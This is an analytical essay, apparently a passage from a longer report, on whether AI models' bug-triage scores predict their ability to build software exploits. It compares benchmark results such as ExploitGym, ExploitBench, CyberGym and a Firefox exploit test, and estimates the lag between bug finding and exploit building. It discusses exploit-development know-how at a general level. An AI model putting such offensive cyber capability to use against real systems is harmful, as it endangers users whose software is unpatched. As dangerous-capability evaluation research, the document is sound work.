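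A single exploit can considerably change the correlation between triggering bugs and achieving code execution. Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent software, where it triggered 31 bugs, built engine primitives for 20 and achieved code execution on one. In the main test, GPT-5.5 had used the same bug to redirect the program but not to run its own instructions. Replacing GPT-5.5's main test results with its Codex results raises the correlation from 0.55 to 0.73.

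It is also unclear whether the same people tested all nine models. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran the trials of its own models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify, but Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. All the models used the same test software and the grading is automatic, so who ran the trials probably made little difference to the scores. Still, a comparison between companies' models is more convincing when one independent group runs them all.

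### Newer models

The eight-way tie at zero didn't last long. Anthropic has since run its newer models on ExploitBench with their safety filters off, giving each one five attempts per bug with coaching and five without, or 410 in total. The first four rows are from July 2026, and the last is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September:

| Model | Average flags per coached attempt (of 16) | Attempts that achieved code execution (of 410) |
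|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.61 | 222 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but this is only weak evidence that models that trigger more bugs also exploit more, because the average includes the flags for primitives and code execution. Anthropic didn't publish separate triggering counts for these models. The public leaderboard has the same limitation, since its main score is the average share of flags a model earns, according to the research group Epoch AI. A model that reached and triggered every bug but went no further would score about 31%, and a model that triggered fewer bugs but built primitives for some of them could get the same score.

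OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark, which leaves no room to measure further improvement. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have learned about these public bugs in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, lists Astra at 39.0% on the new set and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.5%, compared with Sol's 78.5% on the original benchmark. Contamination probably explains only part of Sol's drop, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of code execution, which is much harder than earning an average share of the flags.

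Triggering scores approached their ceiling sooner. In June, Anthropic reported results for three models on CyberGym, which tests triggering, and on its Firefox exploit test:

| Model | CyberGym bugs triggered | Firefox attempts with a full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 88.4% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. But they differ by less than six percentage points in triggering and by almost 80 in exploitation. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two tests use different bugs and the Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox. A triggering score could still rank these models correctly without showing how much more dangerous the better ones were.

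Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that even the order becomes unreliable once models crowd together near the top. In it, a model has to find its own bug through about 830 entry points into open-source software, and the grader records separately whether it caused a memory crash and whether it took control of the program:

| Model | Targets crashed | Programs it took control of |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 |
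| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |

(Anthropic's July report gives 38.5% for Opus 4.8 instead of 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the later one may be the share of targets it failed to crash. It comes last either way.)

The rank correlation across all five models is 0.5, but it falls to exactly zero without Opus 4.8. This test involves finding new bugs, which is harder than triggering a known one, but an evaluator faces the same problem. The four stronger models' crash rates are so close that their order could easily be due to chance. The difference between taking control of four programs and 17 is much harder to attribute to chance, and the crash rates don't reflect it.

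## Judging whether a bug can be exploited

Success at judging exploitability seems more likely to predict exploit construction than success at triggering or diagnosing a bug, because this judgment is the only part of triage that concerns what an attacker could do next. A model that can tell which bugs lead to a takeover presumably has some of the knowledge needed to achieve one. But researchers have rarely measured this judgment on memory-safety bugs, largely because they lack a set of bugs whose exploitability is known.

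### Why a negative verdict is hard to prove

Building a working exploit proves that a bug can be exploited, but a failed attempt doesn't rule that out. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien gives a theoretical reason why a failed attempt isn't proof. He treats a program as an imitation of the ideal machine its developer had in mind. A memory bug can put the real program into a state that the ideal machine doesn't have. The program keeps computing from there, and an attacker who chooses its input can partly steer what it does. Dullien argues that unexploitable bugs are the exception if attackers have enough time to prepare.

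He also shows that it is sometimes possible to prove a bug can't be exploited. His example is a tiny server that stores secrets and returns each one only for the right password. He writes one version with a plain array and another with linked lists, then imagines an attacker who can flip any single bit in memory. The attacker can exploit the linked-list version but can do no better than guess passwords against the array version. The proof depends on the program being very small and simple, and nobody has a comparable proof for a browser or an operating-system kernel.

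It is easy to test exploitability judgments in a circular way. An evaluator needs to know which bugs are exploitable, and the best evidence is a working exploit. If the only exploits come from the model under test, a model that rejects every bug and never tries to exploit one will have a perfect record. Using exploits by other people and models avoids this, but leaves the evaluator unsure about every bug that nobody has exploited yet.

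Judging whether a bug can be exploited may require the skill to build the exploit. If so, a judgment score would predict exploit construction only because it measured the same skill, and the test would take almost as much work as building the exploit. In one V8 task described by Wang and colleagues, the PoC crashed only a debugging build and produced a harmless error in the ordinary one, so an analyst could reasonably have rejected the bug. GPT-5.4 learned that the bug was exploitable largely by exploiting it. It varied the input until the ordinary build read memory out of bounds, and eventually ran its own code, although the exploit stopped working once mitigations were on.

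Some verdicts take less work. An analyst can quickly reject a bug if the faulty write only ever reaches unused padding, and the expert who helped Bajaj and colleagues' agent could rule out unsuitable methods without trying them. So although judging a bug overlaps with building an exploit, a judgment test could still take less work and give an evaluator new information.

### What happened in ExploitGym

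ExploitGym gives agents most of the triage and leaves them to judge and exploit the bug. Each agent receives the source code, a PoC and a description of the bug, but by default not the developers' patch. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel. In the main test, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with mitigations off:

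| Model | Bugs exploited (of 898) | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 102 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 104 minutes |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 67 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 76 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 14 minutes |
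| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 118 minutes |

These models are no longer the strongest, but the differences between them are still useful. Mythos Preview exploited 157 bugs, while GLM-5.1 exploited only four. Inability to trigger the bugs can't explain this gap, because every agent had a proof of concept for every bug.

Whether a bug is exploitable also depends on the configuration. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard mitigations on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. None of the four weakest models exploited anything. A verdict of "exploitable" could be right for one build of a program and wrong for another, so a fair test has to specify which mitigations are on.

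### Giving up early

Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited fewer than half as many bugs. The records of its attempts show that it often decided a bug was not exploitable and stopped, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, Opus 4.7 made 54 model calls per task, compared with 286 for Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Opus 4.7 at a lower one.

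It is hard to tell how many of these verdicts were wrong. Across all of Wang and colleagues' runs, at least one agent exploited 239 of the 898 bugs. If Opus 4.7 had rejected all 891 bugs that it failed to exploit, it would have been demonstrably wrong about 232 of them, or 26%. It might have been right about the rest. The number of known mistakes depends on how hard other agents have tried. The two-hour runs exploited 190 different bugs in total, and six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 added another 49. Some of the 49 may be due to luck on a second attempt rather than the extra time, but longer runs could still expose wrong verdicts that two-hour runs miss.

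ExploitBench provides a rough check on whether Opus 4.7 and Gemini gave up on bugs they could have exploited, because its instructions tell agents not to give up. Lee and Brumley consider the engine-primitive stage of their test roughly equivalent to ExploitGym's default setting, which has mitigations off.

| Model | Engine primitives in ExploitBench (of 41 bugs) | V8 bugs exploited in ExploitGym (of 185) |
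|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 27 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 3 |

The three models did about equally well in ExploitBench, but in ExploitGym GPT-5.5 exploited nine times as many V8 bugs as Opus 4.7. The tests also differ in that ExploitBench supplies the patch and allows three attempts. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own agent software, which also improved its results in ExploitBench. Early rejection still probably explains a good part of the gap. If so, ExploitGym understated what Opus 4.7 and Gemini could do with a more insistent prompt.

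But giving up can also be sensible. When Opus 4.6 had six hours per task, it made almost all of its progress in the first 30 minutes and stalled at about 15 successes. In the main test, Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.40 per task, or about $440 per successful exploit, while Opus 4.6 cost $21.76 per task, or about $1,300 per successful exploit. A model that is weak at building exploits is often right that it can't exploit a bug, even when someone else could. An evaluator should decide whether the model has to judge if it can exploit the bug itself or if anyone can.

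### How a wrong verdict affects both scores

A model that wrongly rejects an exploitable bug loses a point for judgment and also loses the chance to build the exploit. If some models do this more than others, both of their scores will be lower. The resulting correlation could look like evidence that models with better judgment are also better at building exploits, when the low-scoring models had just not attempted exploits for the bugs they rejected. Wrongly accepting a bug also lowers the judgment score, but it wastes some time without lowering the exploit score.

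Because of this difference, the model that judges bugs better can get the lower exploit score. Two more invented models, Fir and Hazel, are tested on 100 bugs, of which 40 are exploitable. Each model attempts only the bugs it judges exploitable, and it succeeds on half of the attempted bugs that really are exploitable.

| Model | Bugs judged exploitable | Correct verdicts | Exploitable bugs recognized | Exploits built |
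|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 100 | 40 | 40 of 40 | 20 |
| Hazel | 20 | 72 | 16 of 40 | 8 |

Hazel gives far more correct verdicts, but Fir builds more than twice as many exploits. The two are equally skilled at building, and Fir accepts every bug without judging it. A test that reported only the share of correct verdicts would rank Hazel above Fir, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about attacks.

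An evaluator could avoid this by recording the model's verdict on each bug and then making the model try to exploit every bug regardless, so that a successful exploit could disprove a verdict of "not exploitable". ExploitBench discourages agents from giving up but doesn't ask them for a verdict first. Records of ordinary attempts are a poor substitute, because agents also stop for reasons other than judging a bug unexploitable. For example, GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 declined 23.

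### Taking control through a different bug

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview weren't the only models in ExploitGym to capture secrets through bugs other than the assigned one:

| Model | Secrets captured | Through the assigned bug | Through another bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 (31%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 (17%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 (58%) |
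| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 (33%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 (64%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 (22%) |

Usually, while studying the assigned bug, the agent found a more useful flaw nearby, such as similar code with weaker checks. Less often, it concluded that the assigned bug was not exploitable and searched the program for another by reading the source code or running a fuzzer.

Those rarer cases resemble the four CyberBinGym attempts in which GPT-5.6 switched bugs. The agent may have been right about the assigned bug. In that case, a prediction about that bug would also have been right, but it would have missed the takeover. In the more common pattern, studying one bug helped the agent exploit another, which is a different problem for same-bug predictions.

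After deciding that a bug can't be exploited, one agent may stop while another looks for a different bug. Opus 4.6 captured 21 secrets through other bugs and Opus 4.7 captured two, perhaps because Opus 4.7 often ended its attempts early. To predict whether an agent will take over a program, an evaluator therefore needs to know both how accurately the agent judges bugs and what it does after rejecting one.

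AI judges decided whether a successful attempt used the assigned bug or another one, and they seem reliable. Two experts checked 58 successful attempts. A GPT-5.5 judge matched their verdicts on all 58, and an Opus 4.6 judge matched on 56. In both mismatches, the Opus judge credited the agent with using the assigned bug when it had used another. Only the Opus judge, which ran in Claude Code, assessed the attempts by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so the assigned-bug counts for those two models may be slightly too high.

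### Bugs that experts and tools underrated

People also wrongly rule out exploits. Lee and Brumley report cases in which experienced exploit researchers expected a V8 bug to allow much less than Mythos Preview eventually achieved with it. In one case, Lee and the person who wrote the original exploit for the bug had privately discussed a route and rejected it as too complex to work reliably, but Mythos Preview made it work.

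Those experts may have judged correctly what a person could do in a reasonable time. An agent that will repeat a tedious process hundreds of times can use methods a person wouldn't bother with. A verdict based on human effort may therefore become wrong as models improve. These are also individual cases, so they don't show how often experts are wrong.

Automatic labels have a similar weakness. The kernel survey *SoK* describes how researchers used the tool SyzScope to explore what else could happen after crashes found by syzbot, Google's kernel fuzzing service. A large share of the bugs that syzbot had labelled low-risk allowed high-risk primitives, including control over what the kernel ran next. Syzbot's labels were based on the symptom the fuzzer happened to produce, much as Lantern's crash report shows only a bad read.

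Human judgment still seems to help predict which bugs can be exploited. Wang and colleagues found that agents exploited V8 bugs reported by people more often than bugs reported by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system. They note that people tend to report bugs that are more severe and more clearly useful to an attacker. People may therefore be roughly judging exploitability when they choose which bugs to report, although people and fuzzers also find different kinds of bugs.

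XBOW (2026), a security company that tested Mythos Preview, called the model's judgment mixed. The model could be too literal and conservative, but it also tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. Telling such a model to be bolder would fix some of its overly cautious judgments but make its overstatements worse.

### How accurate the verdicts are

The best published accuracy figures come from a different kind of problem. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could tell if a known vulnerability in a software library affected a project that used the library. This matters because automatic scanners raise an alert whenever a project includes a vulnerable version, even if the project never runs the faulty code. The 75 test cases came from Go, Python and Java projects, and human annotators judged that the project was affected in 22 cases (29%).

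Each agent had ten minutes to give a verdict and, if it judged the project unaffected, to choose a reason. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Affected projects recognized | "Affected" verdicts that were right | Verdict and reason both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 72.7% | 88.7% | 78.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 87.9% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 68.2% | 77.8% | 74.7% |
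| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 68.2% | 74.6% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2% | 53.0% | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 67.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.8% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 40.9% | 62.7% | 58.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 71.1% | 54.6% | 75.1% | 59.1% |

The first column makes the models look better than they are, because a program that always answered "not affected" would score 70.7%. The second column is more useful for early warning. GPT-5.5 gave slightly more correct verdicts than Opus 4.6 but missed 27% of the affected projects, compared with 12% for Opus.

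Every model did worse when it also had to give the right reason, but some of those errors are debatable. Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 had chosen one particular wrong reason, and found its explanation also defensible in four. The annotators sometimes disagreed too: when a second person reviewed the initial labels, 88.3% needed no change.

ExploitBench also evaluated five of these models, which allows a rough test of the across-model claim. The rank correlation between correct verdicts in VEX-Bench and engine primitives in ExploitBench is 0.76. The correlation between triggering bugs and building engine primitives is 0.82. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few models, and they don't suggest that judging exploitability predicts success at building engine primitives better than triggering bugs does.

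The ExploitGym results are a clearer reason to doubt that triage success predicts exploit success. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally accurate in VEX-Bench, but GPT-5.5 exploited eight times as many bugs in ExploitGym. GLM-5.1's verdicts were only a few points less accurate than theirs, but it exploited just four bugs. This may be because the two benchmarks require such different judgments. In VEX-Bench, 38 of the 53 unaffected projects were unaffected mainly because they couldn't reach the vulnerable code. An agent can often work that out by reading the program, without considering what an attacker could do with corrupted memory.

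Much larger checks exist for the simpler question of whether a reported bug is real. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The confirmed bugs include some that maintainers may never fix, for example because the program doesn't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic also publishes severity ratings from Claude and the outside firms, but agreement between them wouldn't prove that anyone could build an exploit.

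### Verdicts on memory-safety bugs

In *Aftershock*, a study of Android, Shehada and Qian (2026) come closer to the test that evaluators need. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the public fixes for Linux kernel bugs and had it look for bugs that an ordinary app could exploit on Android versions that still lacked the fix. The model first judged from the code whether each bug was present, whether its effect was serious enough, and whether an ordinary app could reach it under Android's permissions and settings. It approved 152 bugs. An agent then tried to trigger them and succeeded with only 38.

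More than 60% of the failures involved permissions, and about 20% more involved kernel features that were switched off. The model had checked for both before approving the bugs, so its judgments from reading alone were often too optimistic. But the agents gave up quickly when they met these obstacles, so some of the bugs may have been exploitable.

Shehada and Qian then asked the agents to exploit the 38 bugs they had triggered, with Android's normal mitigations on and a limit of $1,250 per bug:

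| Outcome | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Exploit passed independent checks | 17 |
| Exploit worked in development, but the budget ran out before it passed the checks | 2 |
| Budget ran out before a working exploit | 14 |
| Agent concluded that no exploit was possible | 5 |

Only five of the 21 failures ended with the agent judging the bug unexploitable, so this model gave up much less often than Opus 4.7 did in ExploitGym. In those five cases, Shehada and Qian found that the agent had identified specific obstacles, such as an out-of-bounds write that reached only padding.

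They also checked the results against published exploits, which existed for only ten of the 38 bugs. The agents had exploited seven of the ten and run out of money on the other three, so no published exploit contradicts a negative verdict. That is mildly reassuring, but if the three missed exploits had fallen at random among the 21 failures, there would still have been about a 42% chance that none involved a bug with a negative verdict.

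The cost of triggering a bug was a surprisingly good predictor of whether the agent could exploit it. The agent exploited 16 of the 24 bugs (67%) that it had triggered for less than $12, but only one of the 14 (7%) that cost more. The $12 cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, so it would probably do less well on new bugs. Shehada and Qian suggest that some bugs, such as race conditions, are hard both to trigger and to exploit. By contrast, CyberBinGym reported more exploits among the more complex tasks, so triggering cost may be useful only for certain kinds of software. Still, any triggering test can record it at no extra expense, and the model doesn't have to judge whether the bug is exploitable.

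## How long exploit building has lagged behind bug finding

Shehada and Qian tested a single model, so their results can't show whether models learned to trigger bugs before they learned to exploit them. Showing that requires dated results from successive models. The best such series comes from Anthropic's work on Firefox, although it measures finding and triggering bugs, not diagnosing them.

### From two exploits to 181

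Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox for flaws in January 2026 (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Opus AI model discovers 22 Firefox bugs*). The model found its first use-after-free in 20 minutes (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). It went through nearly 6,000 source files in two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

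The team then asked the model to exploit the bugs it had reported. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Ben Asher and colleagues estimate that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

Even those two exploits worked only in an easier environment than a real browser, a cut-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that would normally contain an attack. According to a companion post, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), the team made about 350 attempts and varied the hints to give the model the best chance. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5, failed completely on the same test.

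On April 7, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had built working Firefox exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the program another 29 times. The two tests are close enough to compare, since Carlini and colleagues describe theirs as a rerun of the earlier experiment, again without the sandbox. In the new version, each model made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of crashes, and had to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere. Anthropic also ran this version with Opus 4.6. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the results, gives Opus 4.6's success rate as 0.8%, or two exploits in 250 attempts, compared with Mythos Preview's 181 on the same test.

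Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful attempts relied on the same two bugs. The model could exploit four bugs in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. *Firefox 147* reports that when Anthropic removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The improvement over Opus 4.6 was still real, because Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and almost never succeeded. But an evaluator whose test set lacked those bugs might have concluded in April that exploit construction was a long way off.

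The system card doesn't grade choosing a crash separately from exploiting it. Each attempt gets one grade, for no progress, partial control or a full exploit, so a model that picks the right bug but fails to exploit it can get the same zero as a model that picks the wrong one.

Anthropic's later system cards treat the share of attempts with at least partial control as a sign of how well a model finds vulnerabilities. That seems wrong, because the model receives the crashes at the start. Partial control is better understood as an early stage of exploit construction.

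### Putting dates on the two skills

Anthropic's models have taken both CyberGym and the Firefox test over several months, which makes a rough timeline possible:

| Model | Date | CyberGym bugs triggered | At least partial control in Firefox | Full Firefox exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 51% | – | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | 67% | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 83% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
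| Opus 4.8 | By June | 78.1% | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 83.8% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | – | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | – | – | 98.0% |

The date for Opus 4.6 is its release date, as given by TechRadar, although Anthropic was using the model before then. The CyberGym score for Opus 4.5 comes from *Section 3*, a companion page to *Firefox 147*, and its Firefox result comes from the March test. The two newest models have no CyberGym scores because Anthropic dropped the benchmark once scores neared the ceiling. (Anthropic's June figure of 70.8% for Mythos Preview's full exploits differs from the April one by only four attempts.)

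The lead time depends on what counts as being good at each skill. These are the intervals for three pass marks on each test:

| Pass mark for triggering | First full exploit (Opus 4.6, February) | Exploits in half of attempts (Mythos Preview, April) | Exploits in 90% of attempts (Mythos 5.1, September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Opus 4.5, November) | 2.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 65% (Opus 4.6, February) | 0 | 2 months | 7 months |
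| 80% (Mythos Preview, April) | −2 months | 0 | 5 months |

The negative figure means the first exploit came before models passed the triggering mark. The middle column's estimate of two to four and a half months is probably the most useful. A single success in hundreds of attempts is too low a bar for exploit construction, and a 90% bar would mean waiting until models were nearly perfect at it. For triggering, 80% is too close to the top of the benchmark to work as an early warning.

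That estimate is for the most capable models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared only with selected partners. Among the generally released models in this series, Opus 5 was the first to exploit Firefox in at least half of its attempts, which lengthens the lead to between five and a half and eight months. Even that overstates what an ordinary customer could do in July, because Anthropic ran the test with its safeguards off, and SecurityWeek reports that the released version of Opus 5 blocks exploit generation.

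Inside Anthropic, the lag between bug finding and exploit building was probably shorter than the release dates suggest. Carlini and colleagues describe results from a month of testing before the April announcement, so Anthropic may have been testing Mythos Preview at about the time it published the Opus 4.6 results. The model also improved before its announcement. Epoch AI explains that some people who doubted its cyber abilities had been talking about an earlier version. Outsiders can't tell when a version first became good at building exploits.

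### Other software, other answers

Models were still getting better at finding bugs when they became good at exploiting them. In Anthropic's search through about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 and took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* compares the 271 vulnerabilities Mythos found in Firefox with the 22 Opus 4.6 found. The two models searched different versions of the browser, and perhaps with different amounts of effort, so the ratio means little. But bug finding and exploit building both improved sharply from one model to the other, which makes it hard to treat progress in one as an early warning of progress in the other.

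ExploitGym would give a later date for exploit construction, because Mythos Preview would miss a 50% pass mark. It exploited about ten times as many bugs as Opus 4.6, but that was only 17% of the tasks. A 50% mark may be too high, since some of the bugs may be unexploitable.

Anthropic has since run newer models on a slightly smaller version of ExploitGym, with 869 tasks. Opus 5, which is generally available, came close to the restricted Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task, but the commentator thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind when they had six. The two-hour results alone could therefore suggest that Opus 5 had caught up. Mythos 5.1 then improved on Mythos 5.

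There may have been no lag after February for kernel primitives. Opus 4.6 built the required primitive in 14 of KEX-bench's 25 Linux tasks, even without a PoC, although it almost always failed to build a full Firefox exploit. An evaluator who required only a primitive would therefore have recorded success with this model.

A model can lag at exploit construction without lagging at attacks in general. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 on attacks against simulated networks. According to the institute's findings, which Anthropic reproduces, Opus 5 performed roughly level with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed one simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can often get in without building a new memory exploit.

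### With the defences on

The Firefox test left out important defences, so its April date could be too early for attacks on real systems. But Mythos Preview had built some complete exploits by then. Carlini and colleagues describe one for a web browser that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped two layers of sandboxing. They don't give a success rate for such attacks, so it's hard to say whether the model was good at them or had managed only a few.

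Shehada and Qian's Android study gives a clearer measure because GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as publicly available, built the study's 17 exploits with production defences turned on. Lightweight automated screening had selected the study's 152 candidate bugs from 10,301 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026.

Shehada and Qian also ran each of those exploits ten times on a freshly started virtual phone, and the median success rate was 90%. The agent then adapted nine of the exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, succeeding in 12 of 14 trials. These tests were much more realistic than those on the cut-down Firefox engine, although the attacker still had to get an app onto the phone.

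OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If the Android results reflect what the model could do at launch, exploit building lagged behind Opus 4.6's triggering score by four to five months and behind Opus 4.5's by about seven. Shehada and Qian didn't publish their results until November, so people who relied on published evidence would have learned of this ability about five months after the model appeared.

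The lag on a single bug is far shorter than the lag between generations of models. A successful Android exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321, including triggering the bug. Triggering accounted for only about 2% of the total cost of the 17 successes, so exploit construction was still by far the more expensive part, though it had become affordable.

Attacking current software through unknown flaws is harder still. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that success rates against current, widely used systems remained low. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop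 new ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. By that standard, exploit building lagged bug finding by a little over nine months, counting from Opus 4.5.

### What a year of vendor tests adds

The security company Forescout compared models a year apart. It used four small problems, two that asked for the flaw in a piece of code and two that asked for a working exploit:

| | 2025 (50 models) | 2026 (8 models) |
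|---|---|---|
| Bug-finding tasks | 45% of models passed | All passed |
| Exploit tasks | 7% passed | 4 of 8 built the simpler exploit, 2 of 8 the harder one |

At face value, models in 2026 built simple exploits about as well as models in 2025 found simple bugs, which suggests a lag of about a year. That is longer than any figure in the middle column of the Anthropic estimate.

Several things make the comparison unreliable. Forescout chose the 2026 models largely because they succeeded its best performers of 2025 or scored well on other benchmarks, which would have raised the pass rates even without any progress. It also switched from chatbots to agents that could run tools themselves. GPT-5.3-Codex refused the exploit tasks, so it counts as a failure regardless of its ability. Forescout sells AI security products, and dramatic progress in attacks is good for its business, although it does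 publish the result for each model it tested in 2026.

The individual results also show that bug finding doesn't have to come before exploit building. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini-high each built the harder exploit with a researcher's help, but neither fully identified the flaw in one of the bug-finding tasks. In 2026, Kimi K2.5 built both exploits and DeepSeek v3.2 built neither. But DeepSeek found a serious flaw in one of five runs on a harder bug-finding task, which used real software for managing Wi-Fi logins, while Kimi found none. One success in five runs could be luck, and the exploit tasks were much simpler than exploiting a browser, but this is the opposite of what the over-time claim predicts.

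### How firm the estimate is

Better elicitation could lengthen or shorten the lead time. Ben Asher and colleagues write that Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym in late 2025, but its published score is 51%. They may have been counting bugs that the model triggered at least once in repeated attempts, while the published scores count only one attempt per bug. If so, an evaluator who allowed repeated attempts could conclude that models passed 80% on triggering bugs in November instead of April. The lead time before Mythos Preview's exploits would then be four and a half months instead of zero.

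Exploit scores are just as open to revision. Ben Asher and colleagues call their Firefox result a lower bound on what Opus 4.6 could do. A better setup might have produced more exploits in February and shortened exploit building's lag behind bug finding. However, Opus 4.6 barely improved in ExploitGym when it had six hours per task instead of two, which is some evidence against a large hidden ability.

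Training choices also affect the lag. Opus 4.8 appeared after Mythos Preview and triggered almost as many CyberGym bugs, but it rarely built a full Firefox exploit. Opus 5 then nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding bugs but remained well behind at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes this gap as deliberate, because the company avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. If so, part of the lag results from one developer's decision, and a different developer could shorten it.

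The estimate's biggest weakness is that it rests on one transition, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, at one company and on a test dominated by two bugs. The later move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 looks similar, but it isn't independent evidence, because Anthropic built those models too and already knew how to make one that was good at exploits. The estimated lag of two to four and a half months in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how long the next developer will take.

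Kimi K3 may be a second case. In CyberBinGym, it triggered most of the bugs but exploited none, similar to Opus 4.6 in February, although the benchmarks differ. If a later Kimi model becomes good at building exploits, the time between the two models would be the first real test of the estimated lag outside Anthropic.

### Whether that is long enough to act on

A few months is enough time for a developer to run an exploit test and restrict access to a model. OpenAI moved faster than that with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the most serious level of cyber ability in its safety framework. It released the model with stronger protections 27 days later. But OpenAI was responding to direct tests of the model's cyber abilities and already had a framework in place.

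The lag is too short for people who have to repair software on other people's devices. Shehada and Qian tracked fixes for the bugs they had exploited and found eight cases in which a fix reached a Pixel phone during the study. The median delay after the original Linux fix was 181 days. All eight took more than 60 days, so a two-month lead would have ended before any arrived. Even four and a half months would have been too short for at least half. Speeding up the whole update process would presumably take longer than delivering one fix.

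People also have to recognize the warning while there is still time to act. Ben Asher and colleagues correctly predicted that the gap between finding and exploiting bugs wouldn't last very long, but they gave no date. In late May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months, but it happened sooner than that. In June, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens, and by October Shehada and Qian were using Sol as an off-the-shelf model.

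The public's warning was shorter than any of the lead times based on release dates. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 results on March 6, 32 days before it announced Mythos Preview.

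## Triage scores as early warning for cyber thresholds

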